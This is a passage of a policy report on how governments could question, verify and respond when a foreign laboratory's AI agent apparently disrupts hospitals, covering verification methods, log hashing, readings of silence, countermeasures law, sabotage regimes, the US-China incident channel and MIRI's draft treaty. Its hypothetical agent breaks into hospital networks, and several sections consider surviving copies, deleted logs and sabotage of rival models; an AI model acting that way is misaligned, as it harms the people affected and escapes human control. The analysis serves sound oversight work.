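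**Inspectors from rival states.** In a joint experiment in August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the yield of one nuclear explosion at each country's test site and compared their methods. Neither side had to trust the other's figures because each had its own people and instruments there. For an AI incident, engineers from A and B could open the same logs together at the laboratory and repeat the same test on the same model. They could confirm what the surviving records contain and how the model behaves now, but could not recover records deleted before they arrived. A's security service would worry that B's engineers had come to steal the model, and B's public might suspect that A had prepared the site.

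Outside evaluators working inside a company could help check its answer. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack is an example of what they can produce. Evaluators who already know a company's systems can start within days and can interpret behaviour that foreign diplomats could not. But they see only what the company gives them, and a company that dislikes their findings may refuse them access next time. B would want to know who pays them and whether they asked for any records they didn't get. A Chinese laboratory would probably distrust an American evaluator, even one independent of American companies.

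**Government AI institutes.** Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release, with their agreement. Such institutes have technical staff who can work with secret material, and a government can send them to a laboratory without giving a foreigner access. They can confirm whether a model repeats a dangerous behaviour under test conditions. Unless the law gives them more powers, they can't force a company to hand over its messages or reveal what its managers knew. A's institute is also part of the government that has to answer, so B has reason to distrust it, and A would likewise distrust B's.

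The best response to this distrust is to have people with opposing interests check the answer together. If A's institute, an evaluator chosen by B and the hospitals' own experts agree on a fact, it is hard to see who would have a motive to invent it. They will probably agree on fewer facts than a secretariat would report, but other governments would find those facts the hardest to dismiss.

### What AI verification methods can do today

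Researchers have studied how rival governments could check each other's AI work, mainly to support agreements that limit it. Two reviews cover most of the ideas. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look at how governments could locate AI chips, check that nobody is using them for a very large training run, and confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six largely independent layers of verification:

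1. Security features built into AI chips keep traces of what the chips did.
2. Devices on the cables between chips copy the data that passes.
3. Sensors measure, for example, how much power the chips use, and inspectors compare this with the work that the operator declared.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence services collect information in their own ways.

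Much of this work tries to confirm a fact without exposing a secret. Suppose B wants to know whether a laboratory's logs contain a certain command. The two sides can agree on a search program and run it in a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, so that B gets the result without seeing the logs. Basic versions of these chips exist, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they are secure enough against a determined government. The two sides can also rerun part of the laboratory's declared work on computers they both trust and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order", because each side must be sure that the other cannot use it to steal anything.

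States can already use whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, as well as physical inspections if the host agrees. Most other methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they studied would need years of research first, although one device that could be fitted to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues expect the chip features and the external devices to remain open to circumvention until the research makes substantial progress. Both teams are more hopeful about what people can find out. Baker and colleagues think that the methods based on staff could give some assurance with little preparation, while Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often replace missing technology. However, more access also exposes more secrets.

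Both reviews mostly concern a standing limit, such as a ban on training above a certain size, rather than a past incident. To monitor a limit, inspectors have to show that nobody broke it anywhere, so they need to find nearly all the relevant chips and account for their working hours. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on work that uses thousands of chips for months. An agent that disrupts hospitals might need only a few chips for one night, so it would hardly show up in such accounts.

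Someone checking a past incident has an easier starting point, because the event is known and the task is to trace its cause, not to find every chip in the country. But devices on chips and cables help only if they were already recording at the time. If they weren't, the inquiry depends on whatever records the laboratory kept for its own purposes. The cheapest preparation is therefore to require laboratories to keep full logs of their agents for a fixed period, in a form that nobody can edit without detection.

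Rerunning a model's work may be more useful for investigating incidents than for checking limits. An agent's next step depends on the model, its instructions, the replies it gets from outside and some randomness. The hospitals' servers can supply many of the replies. If the laboratory kept the model version, the instructions and the random settings, experts could replay those replies to the model and compare its commands with those in the hospitals' logs. A long series of identical commands would be strong evidence that the laboratory had disclosed the real instructions, because false ones would probably produce different commands. But small differences between machines can change a model's output, so an honest laboratory might fail to reproduce the run exactly. No government appears to have tried this with another government's model.

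### Checking A's answer about the hospitals

Suppose that A now writes that a laboratory's agent entered the hospitals during a test. The table lists the main claims in its answer.

| Claim in A's answer | What B, C and D can check with their own records | What depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered through a flaw in the hospitals' scheduling software | The route, and the flaw itself, which they can reproduce on a spare machine | Nothing essential |
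| One agent caused all three disruptions | Whether the same commands and addresses appear in all three networks | How many agents the laboratory was running |
| It was active from 02:00 to 09:30 | When it reached and left their systems | When it started, and what it did elsewhere |
| It took no patient records | Which files it opened and how much data left | What the laboratory's machines received |
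| The laboratory stopped it | Only that the traffic ended | Whether somebody stopped it or it moved on |
| Nobody told it to enter hospitals | Nothing directly | The instructions and the staff's messages |
| The laboratory knew nothing until B wrote | Nothing, unless a hospital had warned it earlier | Internal alerts and interviews with staff |
| No copy of the agent survives | Nothing, unless a copy contacts them again | Records of storage, transfers and rented computers |

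The hospitals can report much of what happened to them. Even if the outgoing data was encrypted, its volume limits how much the agent could have taken. If 40 megabytes left a hospital, the agent did not take its whole archive of X-rays. But 40 megabytes could still hold 20,000 short text records of two kilobytes each, so the volume alone would not prove A's claim that the agent took no records.

B can also check for other victims without A's help. It can send the agent's addresses and typical commands to other governments and ask their hospitals to search for them. If a hospital in a fourth country finds the same traces on a night when A says the agent was switched off, A's timeline is wrong.

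B should give A the records it needs to find the agent, such as the logs from one hospital, but keep the logs from another to check the answer. If B hands over everything, a dishonest laboratory can write an account that fits all of it. Police similarly hold back details of a crime that only the culprit would know.

The laboratory can also give B a way to check later that its logs have not been changed since the request, before showing them to anyone. On the day the request arrives, it runs the logs through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and sends B the code. Changing one character in the logs would produce a different code. If the laboratory hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, it can later reveal a single entry and prove that it was in the original logs. With a million entries, the proof takes about 20 further hashes and reveals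 none of the other entries. B should do the same with the hospitals' logs, so that A cannot accuse it of editing them afterwards.

B could then pick 60 connections at random from the records it held back and ask for the matching entries. If the laboratory had removed 5 per cent of its records of those connections, B would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing. If the laboratory had removed a single embarrassing entry out of 10,000, the chance of finding it would be only 0.6 per cent. B could ask for more entries, but each one reveals a little more about the laboratory's systems. The code also proves only that the logs haven't changed since it was sent, so a laboratory that had noticed the incident a week earlier could have edited them first.

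To check the claims in the lower half of the table, B, C and D need people inside A. Joint engineers could read the instructions and try the replay. Separate interviews with the night shift might show when the laboratory noticed, since it is hard for several people to tell the same false story in detail. The claim that no copy survives is the hardest to check, and it matters most to the hospitals. A cloud company in another country could confirm that the laboratory's account there is closed, and transfer records could show that no file large enough to hold the model left the building. Neither would rule out a copy that left by an unrecorded route, so B's hospitals should repair the flaw and keep watching for the agent's traffic even if everything else in A's answer is true.

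## What follows silence or an inadequate answer

A may let the deadline pass or send a short reply that explains nothing. B, C and D then have to decide how much more suspicious this should make them and what they can legally do about it.

### What silence shows

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. As an example with invented figures, suppose country B at first puts the chance that the incident happened in country A's laboratory at 30 per cent. Suppose too that governments give a detailed answer 20 per cent of the time when the incident happened in their laboratory and 80 per cent of the time when it did not.

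It helps to imagine 100 such cases. In 30 of them the government is guilty, and 24 of those 30 refuse to answer. In the other 70 the government is innocent, and 14 refuse. That makes 38 refusals, 24 of them from guilty governments, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt to about 63 per cent. As a formula:

P(guilty, given a refusal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

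Now suppose the laboratory does military work, and secrecy means innocent governments can answer only 30 per cent of the time. Of the 70 innocent governments, 49 refuse. Guilty governments still account for 24 refusals, but the total is 73, so a refusal raises B's suspicion only to about 33 per cent.

| Probability that A is guilty | Innocent governments answer 80% of the time | Innocent governments answer 30% of the time |
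|---|---|---|
| Before B asks | 30% | 30% |
| After a refusal | 63% | 33% |
| After a detailed answer | 10% | 22% |

Silence is evidence of an incident only if innocent governments normally answer. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons to hide in 2002, but Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Other innocent governments may stay silent because a company ignores their letters or a small ministry can't meet the deadline.

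A good procedure makes silence more informative by removing excuses for not answering. It can keep answers confidential, avoid questions about secret designs and allow a short extension. It can also include a record of how often each government answers. If a government answered ten earlier requests on time and ignores the eleventh, the states asking have more reason to worry than if it never answers anybody.

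Once governments know that silence counts against them, guilty ones will more often answer with detailed lies. If they did so 60 per cent of the time, and innocent governments still gave detailed answers 80 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise B's suspicion only to 46 per cent and a detailed answer would lower it only to 24 per cent. B would then learn less from whether A answered and would depend more on checking what A wrote.

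States should assess an incomplete answer in the same way, question by question. A failure to explain why the agent behaved as it did means little, but an innocent laboratory should usually be able to say whether the agent is still running.

### Asking again, publishing and referring the matter

The mildest response is a second letter. Repeating the same question provides little new evidence, because whatever caused the first refusal will probably cause the next. If B treated the two refusals as independent evidence, it would wrongly raise its suspicion in the first example to 87 per cent.

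B would do better to ask a question A can answer without revealing secrets, such as whether the agent has stopped. Suppose B's suspicion starts at the 33 per cent from the second example, and that, among governments that refused the first question, 90 per cent of the innocent ones and 40 per cent of the guilty ones would answer the new one. Another refusal would raise B's suspicion to about 75 per cent, and an answer would lower it to about 18 per cent.

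B can also publish its questions and the dates it sent them. A's own parliament and newspapers may then ask why nobody replied, and victims elsewhere may recognise similarities to what happened to them. But publication can harm an innocent laboratory and may make A less willing to cooperate. B should give A a few days' warning and leave out its suspicions about who was responsible.

The next step is to refer the matter to a body of governments. This works best if the process can continue without a reply from the state being questioned. Under the Moscow Mechanism, for example, six states can start an expert report if that state refuses to invite experts. A body that has to vote may do nothing, as the Security Council did in 2022.

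### How Syria lost its vote

A treaty organisation can also take away some of a member's rights. According to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), the OPCW did this for the first time in April 2021, to Syria.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) describes the events that led to it. The organisation's investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored those weapons, declare any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the conference of all the parties to suspend a state's rights in such a case if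 the Council recommends it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights (JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021)). This was well over the required two thirds of votes cast, but fewer than half of the 193 members. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Council or hold office, but it could still speak and kept all its obligations. In a statement published by the OPCW (2021), 46 delegations stressed that the aim was not to exclude Syria. This was sensible, since a state outside the Convention would have had no obligation to answer.

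The suspension did not get answers out of President Bashar al-Assad. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by his regime. That changed only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Assad's government had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. In May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets.

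Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026 through a consensus decision sponsored by 67 states, according to the German broadcaster DW. The 2021 decision had required it to complete every measure first. The conference relaxed this requirement in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council consider "any progress made" and stated that the case set no precedent. The change let the OPCW reward a cooperative new government without waiting for inspectors to search every site. The lost rights may have given that government one more reason to cooperate, though it also wanted better relations with the West.

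An AI agreement could copy the penalty of suspending a state's rights, but it would probably come too late to help during an incident. Syria lost its vote nine months after the Council's request and four years after the attacks. The case also relied on investigators' findings, and an AI agreement may not have investigators. It also matters which rights are suspended. If the other parties stopped warning A about dangerous agents, the next such agent might spread through A's networks and back into theirs. It would be safer to suspend A's vote and keep sending the warnings.

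If a treaty has no clause on suspension, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties, if they all agree, suspend it in their relations with a state that commits a material breach. Violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose counts as a material breach, so ignoring a request might qualify under an agreement that exists mainly to get questions answered.

### Unfriendly but lawful measures

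Retorsion is the legal term for an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission (2001) gives as examples limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Retorsion requires no proof that A did anything wrong, so B can use it on an unanswered suspicion alone, but normally can't safely go further. B could bar its hospitals from buying the laboratory's products, block the laboratory's network addresses or refuse visas to the laboratory's staff. A country that makes AI chips could stop licensing their export to A.

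Export limits can be unlawful because world trade rules restrict them, with an exception for security. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community and others banned imports from Argentina. The International Law Commission records that the ban was contrary to those rules and that governments disputed whether the security exception covered it. The same measure may therefore be lawful retorsion against a country with no trade agreement but a breach against a country with one.

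These measures favour powerful states. D borrows from A and uses its cloud services, so it has little to withhold, and A can retaliate just as lawfully, whether or not it is innocent. B should announce at the start which answer would end the measures, because A gains nothing by explaining if it expects them to continue whatever it says.

### The conditions for countermeasures

With a countermeasure, B breaks an obligation it owes to A in order to make A comply with its own. The main conditions are in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which are available as Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001):

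1. A has already committed a wrongful act that injured B.
2. B has called on A to stop the act, if it is continuing, and to repair the damage.
3. B has told A that it intends to take countermeasures and has offered to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without waiting for this.
4. The measures are in proportion to the injury, taking account of how serious the wrong was and which rights it affected.

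B may direct the measures only at A, must end them once A complies, and should, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's diplomats and embassies. B must suspend its measures if the wrongful act has stopped and a court that can make binding decisions is hearing the dispute.

The prior wrong is the hardest condition to meet when a state has only a suspicion. The International Law Commission's commentary warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the facts or the law. In the Commission's debate on the rule, one member, Momtaz, noted that a good-faith belief was not enough (International Law Commission's *Summary records of the second part of the fifty-second session* (2000)). Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, mentions suggestions that good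 faith might reduce a mistaken state's responsibility, but not remove it. B therefore could not defend a mistaken countermeasure by showing that it had been 63 or even 95 per cent sure.

Governments disagree about some of the other conditions, especially for cyber operations. Giving notice can reveal what B can do and give the other side time to prepare. Chatham House reports the American view that, beyond necessity and proportionality, the conditions are "far from clear".

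It also argues that a countermeasure can be direct action, such as disabling the computers running an unlawful operation. This would tempt B because it might stop the agent at once. But if the laboratory rents those computers in a third country, A's wrong does not excuse B for violating that country's rights. Disabling the computers might also destroy the logs B has been asking for.

### Whether failing to explain is itself a wrong

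Under the Commission's articles, an omission can be a wrongful act if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations. A foreign ministry's silence is clearly attributable to the state, but it is harder to establish whether the state had an obligation to answer.

| Source of the duty to answer | Is silence itself a wrong? | What B can do about silence alone |
|---|---|---|
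| A treaty with a deadline | Yes, once the deadline has passed | Take proportionate countermeasures, unless the treaty rules them out |
| A political commitment, such as the Vienna Document | No | Take unfriendly but lawful measures |
| General international law | Disputed | Take unfriendly but lawful measures, or countermeasures at its own risk |

If a treaty sets a deadline for replying, B has to prove only that it sent a valid request and got no reply in time. It doesn't have to prove that the agent came from A. B's response must be proportionate to its injury, which is the missing explanation, not the damage to the hospitals. B could refuse to answer A's questions until A replied. The International Law Commission considers measures more likely to be proportionate when they relate to the obligation that was breached. Cancelling an air transport agreement would be harder to justify, unless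 the agent was still running and patients were in danger because A would not say how to stop it.

B has a weaker case for countermeasures if A sends a poor answer than if A sends none. Britain and Russia each told the other in 2021 that its answers were insufficient. A state that took countermeasures over such a disagreement would risk misjudging the answer, which is another reason to let a council or meeting vote on it first.

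Even a clear breach of a duty to explain does not prove that the suspicion was correct. In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council decided that false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach of Iraq's obligations. The United States and Britain cited Iraq's breaches to justify invading in March 2003, but they found no stockpiles of the weapons they had suspected.

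The treaty may also set its own penalties. The International Law Commission explains that special rules replace the general ones only where the two conflict or where the parties meant to exclude the general ones, and treaties often leave that intention unstated. An AI agreement should therefore specify whether suspending a state's vote is the only penalty for silence or whether countermeasures remain available.

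The treaty should also specify to whom A owes the answer. Each injured state can act for itself, but it is uncertain whether other states can take countermeasures in the common interest. The Commission reviewed measures against South Africa, Iraq and Yugoslavia, among others, and found "no clearly recognized entitlement" to do so. If the treaty provides that A owes its answer to every state that signs a joint request, each signatory has its own claim when A stays silent, while a state that only sympathises with them has none.

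If no treaty requires A to answer, its silence is a breach only if the Corfu Channel judgment created a separate duty to explain. Otherwise B has to show some other breach, such as a lack of due diligence if A did nothing about B's warning and the attacks on the hospitals continued. A lack of due diligence is a better basis for countermeasures than the unanswered letter, but B must still show that the attacks come from A's territory.

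B can plead necessity even if A has done nothing wrong. B could do so for switching off a server in A if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril and did not seriously harm an essential interest of A. B cannot easily claim that it had no other way if it never asked A to switch the server off, so even in an emergency it should send a short request first if it has time.

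### Sabotage instead of questions

Some people expect states to restrain one another's AI projects without any agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that goes too far. It could launch cyberattacks, corrupt the rival's models, or destroy its data centres or chip supplies, but the threat alone may be enough. Sabotage has precedents, such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

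Sabotage appeals to a government facing silence because it needs no treaty, council or cooperation from A. The threat might even improve the answers. An innocent government that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to clear up a misunderstanding quickly, so silence would be more informative.

Barnett and Scher are unsure that such a regime would be stable, and they rate its risk of war as high. Each country would have to detect a rival's dangerous work early enough to stop it, and the limits would have to be clear, known to everyone and possible to monitor. Laboratories would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side fixed its weaknesses.

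The threat of sabotage could also make governments less open. A full answer from A would tell B which computers ran the agent and where they were, which a saboteur would need to know. A might respond by moving the laboratory into a bunker and saying nothing more.

The main objection to sabotage is that A may be innocent. In the first numerical example, 14 of the 38 governments that refused to answer were innocent, so sabotage after every refusal would hit an innocent country more than a third of the time. With heavy secrecy, the share rises to two thirds. An innocent A would see an unprovoked attack and might strike back. Whoever routed the original traffic through A would then have started a conflict between two countries that had done each other no harm.

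Governments have acted on such evidence before. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, largely because of a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The United States does not appear to have asked Sudan about the factory first. Outside experts later challenged the evidence, and Washington opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. A country with a leading AI laboratory could retaliate much more forcefully than Sudan, which could do little.

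Sabotage is also badly suited to accidents. The threat of sabotage can deter a government from starting a forbidden project, and perhaps from being careless, but it can't deter an AI agent's escape that nobody intended. An attack on the laboratory might even disable the engineers and systems containing the agent.

Supporters could reply that some projects may be too dangerous to leave alone while diplomats exchange letters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, accepts part of that argument in its draft treaty, which provides for protective actions against dangerous AI development. But a government prepared to act that quickly needs an equally quick way to find out whether it is mistaken. Barnett and Scher ask which emergency channels and de-escalation methods could make a sabotage regime more stable. If B had such a channel, it could tell A what it had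 seen and ask for an answer within hours, before damaging anything.

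## Arrangements agreed and proposed for AI

The United States and China are setting up an emergency channel of roughly the kind that could stop one country from attacking another's computers by mistake. Researchers have drafted more ambitious rules, including a treaty clause with deadlines for answers and a council to judge them.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the talks excluded US export controls on chips. The next day he called it an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports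 that the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers not working for any government.

"National security event" is a high bar. The Medicare intrusion, which exposed nothing very sensitive, might not have met it.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea during Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House announced it on 25 September and the Chinese government a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

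| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

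The texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The term usually means a system far more capable than people, which would exclude nearly all known incidents from the channel. But the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless unless one side later uses it as an excuse not to answer.

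The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry says that He and Bessent lead it under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, and counts the September talks as its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This gives the dialogue senior leaders who already meet often, but also exposes it to tariff disputes. Bessent said the trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, would run for two more months (Mint). In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the US and cancelled several military talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. A government could likewise suspend or cancel talks on AI incidents because of an unrelated dispute.

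On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and Chinese governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that Bessent's published remarks gave no start date or details of how the governments would handle alerts. If the channel does divide incidents by the model's country of origin, it will be hard to apply to models that anyone can download. For example, Washington might ask Beijing about a Chinese model that criminals were running in a third country, where Beijing has neither the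 logs nor any authority.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report mentions the incident channel. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but the phrase is vague. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could settle how the channel will work.

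### A warning line or a right to ask

Little is public about what would trigger a message. After the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* adds that neither government had defined an AI incident or named the body that would use the channel. It also reports that, according to Trump, he and Xi discussed AI only briefly and spent much of that time on his new name for it.

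Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what the missing details might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both descriptions would cover the hospitals in B, C and D. Triolo's would also cover the Medicare case, which Chan's probably would not.

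Triolo also said that the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutes, and that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own systems, so a laboratory whose agent harms someone else's computers may not have to report it. Without better domestic reporting, the officials who run the channel could learn of an incident from news reports.

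Neither government has published any duty to reply. On the public evidence, the channel is therefore a warning line, and the government that knows of an incident decides whether to tell the other. Either side can apparently use it to ask a question, but without a duty to answer, this differs from ordinary diplomacy only in speed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart.

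Washington has also made it harder to ask a neutral question. On 20 November Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although in September he had held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese official who received an American question would have reason to think Washington had already decided on the answer.

A line with no duties is a defensible start because it is easy to accept, and officials who use it for small incidents may come to trust it with larger ones. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Still, two modest promises would turn the line into a limited right to ask. Each government could promise to say within 48 hours whether a named system in its territory had caused a described disruption and whether that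 system was still running. It could also promise to name an office that is staffed day and night. Neither promise would require an inspection or the disclosure of a model's design.

### The clarification clause in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would restrict large training runs, AI chips and certain research to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor these limits and serve as the parties' technical secretariat. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would sit above it.

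Article XI deals with suspicions:

1. Any party may raise a concern about another party's compliance, including an ambiguous situation. It writes to that state and informs the Director-General and the Council.
2. The other state acknowledges the message within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the party that asked may request the Council's help in judging it, and may also request a challenge inspection. The Council may have the technical body collect further documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
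4. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, restrict AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

The drafters halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit to five days because events in computing move quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. The Council has no deadline. The clause sets no standard for a sufficient answer, so a one-line reply on the fifth day would meet the deadline.

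The clause also covers fewer incidents than its wording suggests, because a concern has to be about the agreement, which does not ban every harm AI can do. B could ask whether the agent in its hospitals came from an unmonitored training run or ran on undeclared chips. But if A's laboratory had kept to all the limits and configured a test badly, A could simply answer that it had broken no rule. To cover accidents, an AI agreement would need to let parties ask about harm whether or not anyone had broken a limit.

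Under Article X, a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus. The host must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and until they arrive, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. A search at the gate might catch an engineer carrying out a disk, but it would not stop anyone from deleting logs or sending a model abroad over the network.

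The same article would help when a suspicion comes from an insider. Parties would have to protect people who report violations, offer them and their families asylum, and treat as void any contract that forbids such reports. The engineer who told B's embassy about a copied agent would be much safer than under present law if the copying violated the agreement or posed a serious risk of human extinction.

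Another provision might make A's answers shorter, because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can check it separately. A state that sent the body a laboratory's logs would in effect be sending them to both leading AI powers.

Article XII allows a party to take protective actions if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions must be necessary and proportionate steps to prevent it, and include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and outside emergencies the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Council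 reviews the action, but Article XII does not require its approval beforehand.

### A council of rivals

A council of the United States and China would not be neutral in the way a court tries to be, but rivals can still be useful judges of third parties. If the two governments, each with its own intelligence and experts, both concluded that A's answer about a secret data centre was false, few other governments would suspect them of inventing the finding together.

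Agreement between the United States and China is less reassuring when they share an interest. Both have large AI companies, and neither may want a precedent for opening laboratories to foreigners. They could also trade favours, and B, C and D would have no vote. For example, China could overlook a poor answer from an American ally if the United States did the same for one of China's partners.

The design works worst when the suspected country is a member. An inspection needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of laboratories in their own country. Most of the leading AI companies are in these two countries, so the states most likely to receive serious questions could refuse to let anyone check their answers.

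Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft does not exclude the states in a dispute from the vote. Exclusion would not help much in a council of two, because if the United States had to abstain, China alone would decide whether the Americans had told the truth. Exclusion only works once the Council has several other members, and even then governments may ignore the rule. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but Council members have mostly disregarded this requirement for decades.

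Deadlock could be dangerous because Article XII still allows protective action as a last resort. Suppose China suspects that an American laboratory is close to building superintelligence. It finds the American clarification evasive, and the United States blocks an inspection. China may then decide that its evidence is credible and that protective action is its only remaining option. The United States would sit on the Council that later reviews the action. The parties agree in advance not to treat a proper protective action as a provocation, but a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would be unlikely to concede that the action was proper.

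MIRI's drafters reply that states would use force against such a threat regardless of any treaty, and that written conditions make misuse less likely. They chose short deadlines hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting. That is a good reason for a fast procedure, but the ruling needs a deadline as well as the answer. A state that does not know whether the Council will take three days or three months has little reason to wait. The draft would be safer if the Council had to decide within a few days and an inspection went ahead unless most members outside the dispute voted against it.

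A conditional AI safety treaty that researchers proposed in 2025 would have more of the work done before an incident. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If A's institute had audited the laboratory, it would already know which agents the laboratory ran and what records it kept, so A could answer B much sooner. But the agent in the hospitals might run on a smaller model that nobody had audited.

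### Military incidents

The American and Chinese governments seem to be keeping military matters apart from the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications as a separate result of the September summit. The separation makes sense for staffing, since a company's security engineers and an army's duty officers need to talk to different people.

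The agreement that Bessent announced after Shenzhen shows why a military procedure is also needed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. If such a drone sank a patrol boat, the other government would want to know whether a person had approved the attack, and nothing public indicates how it could ask. The 2024 understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi was narrower and clearer, stating that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

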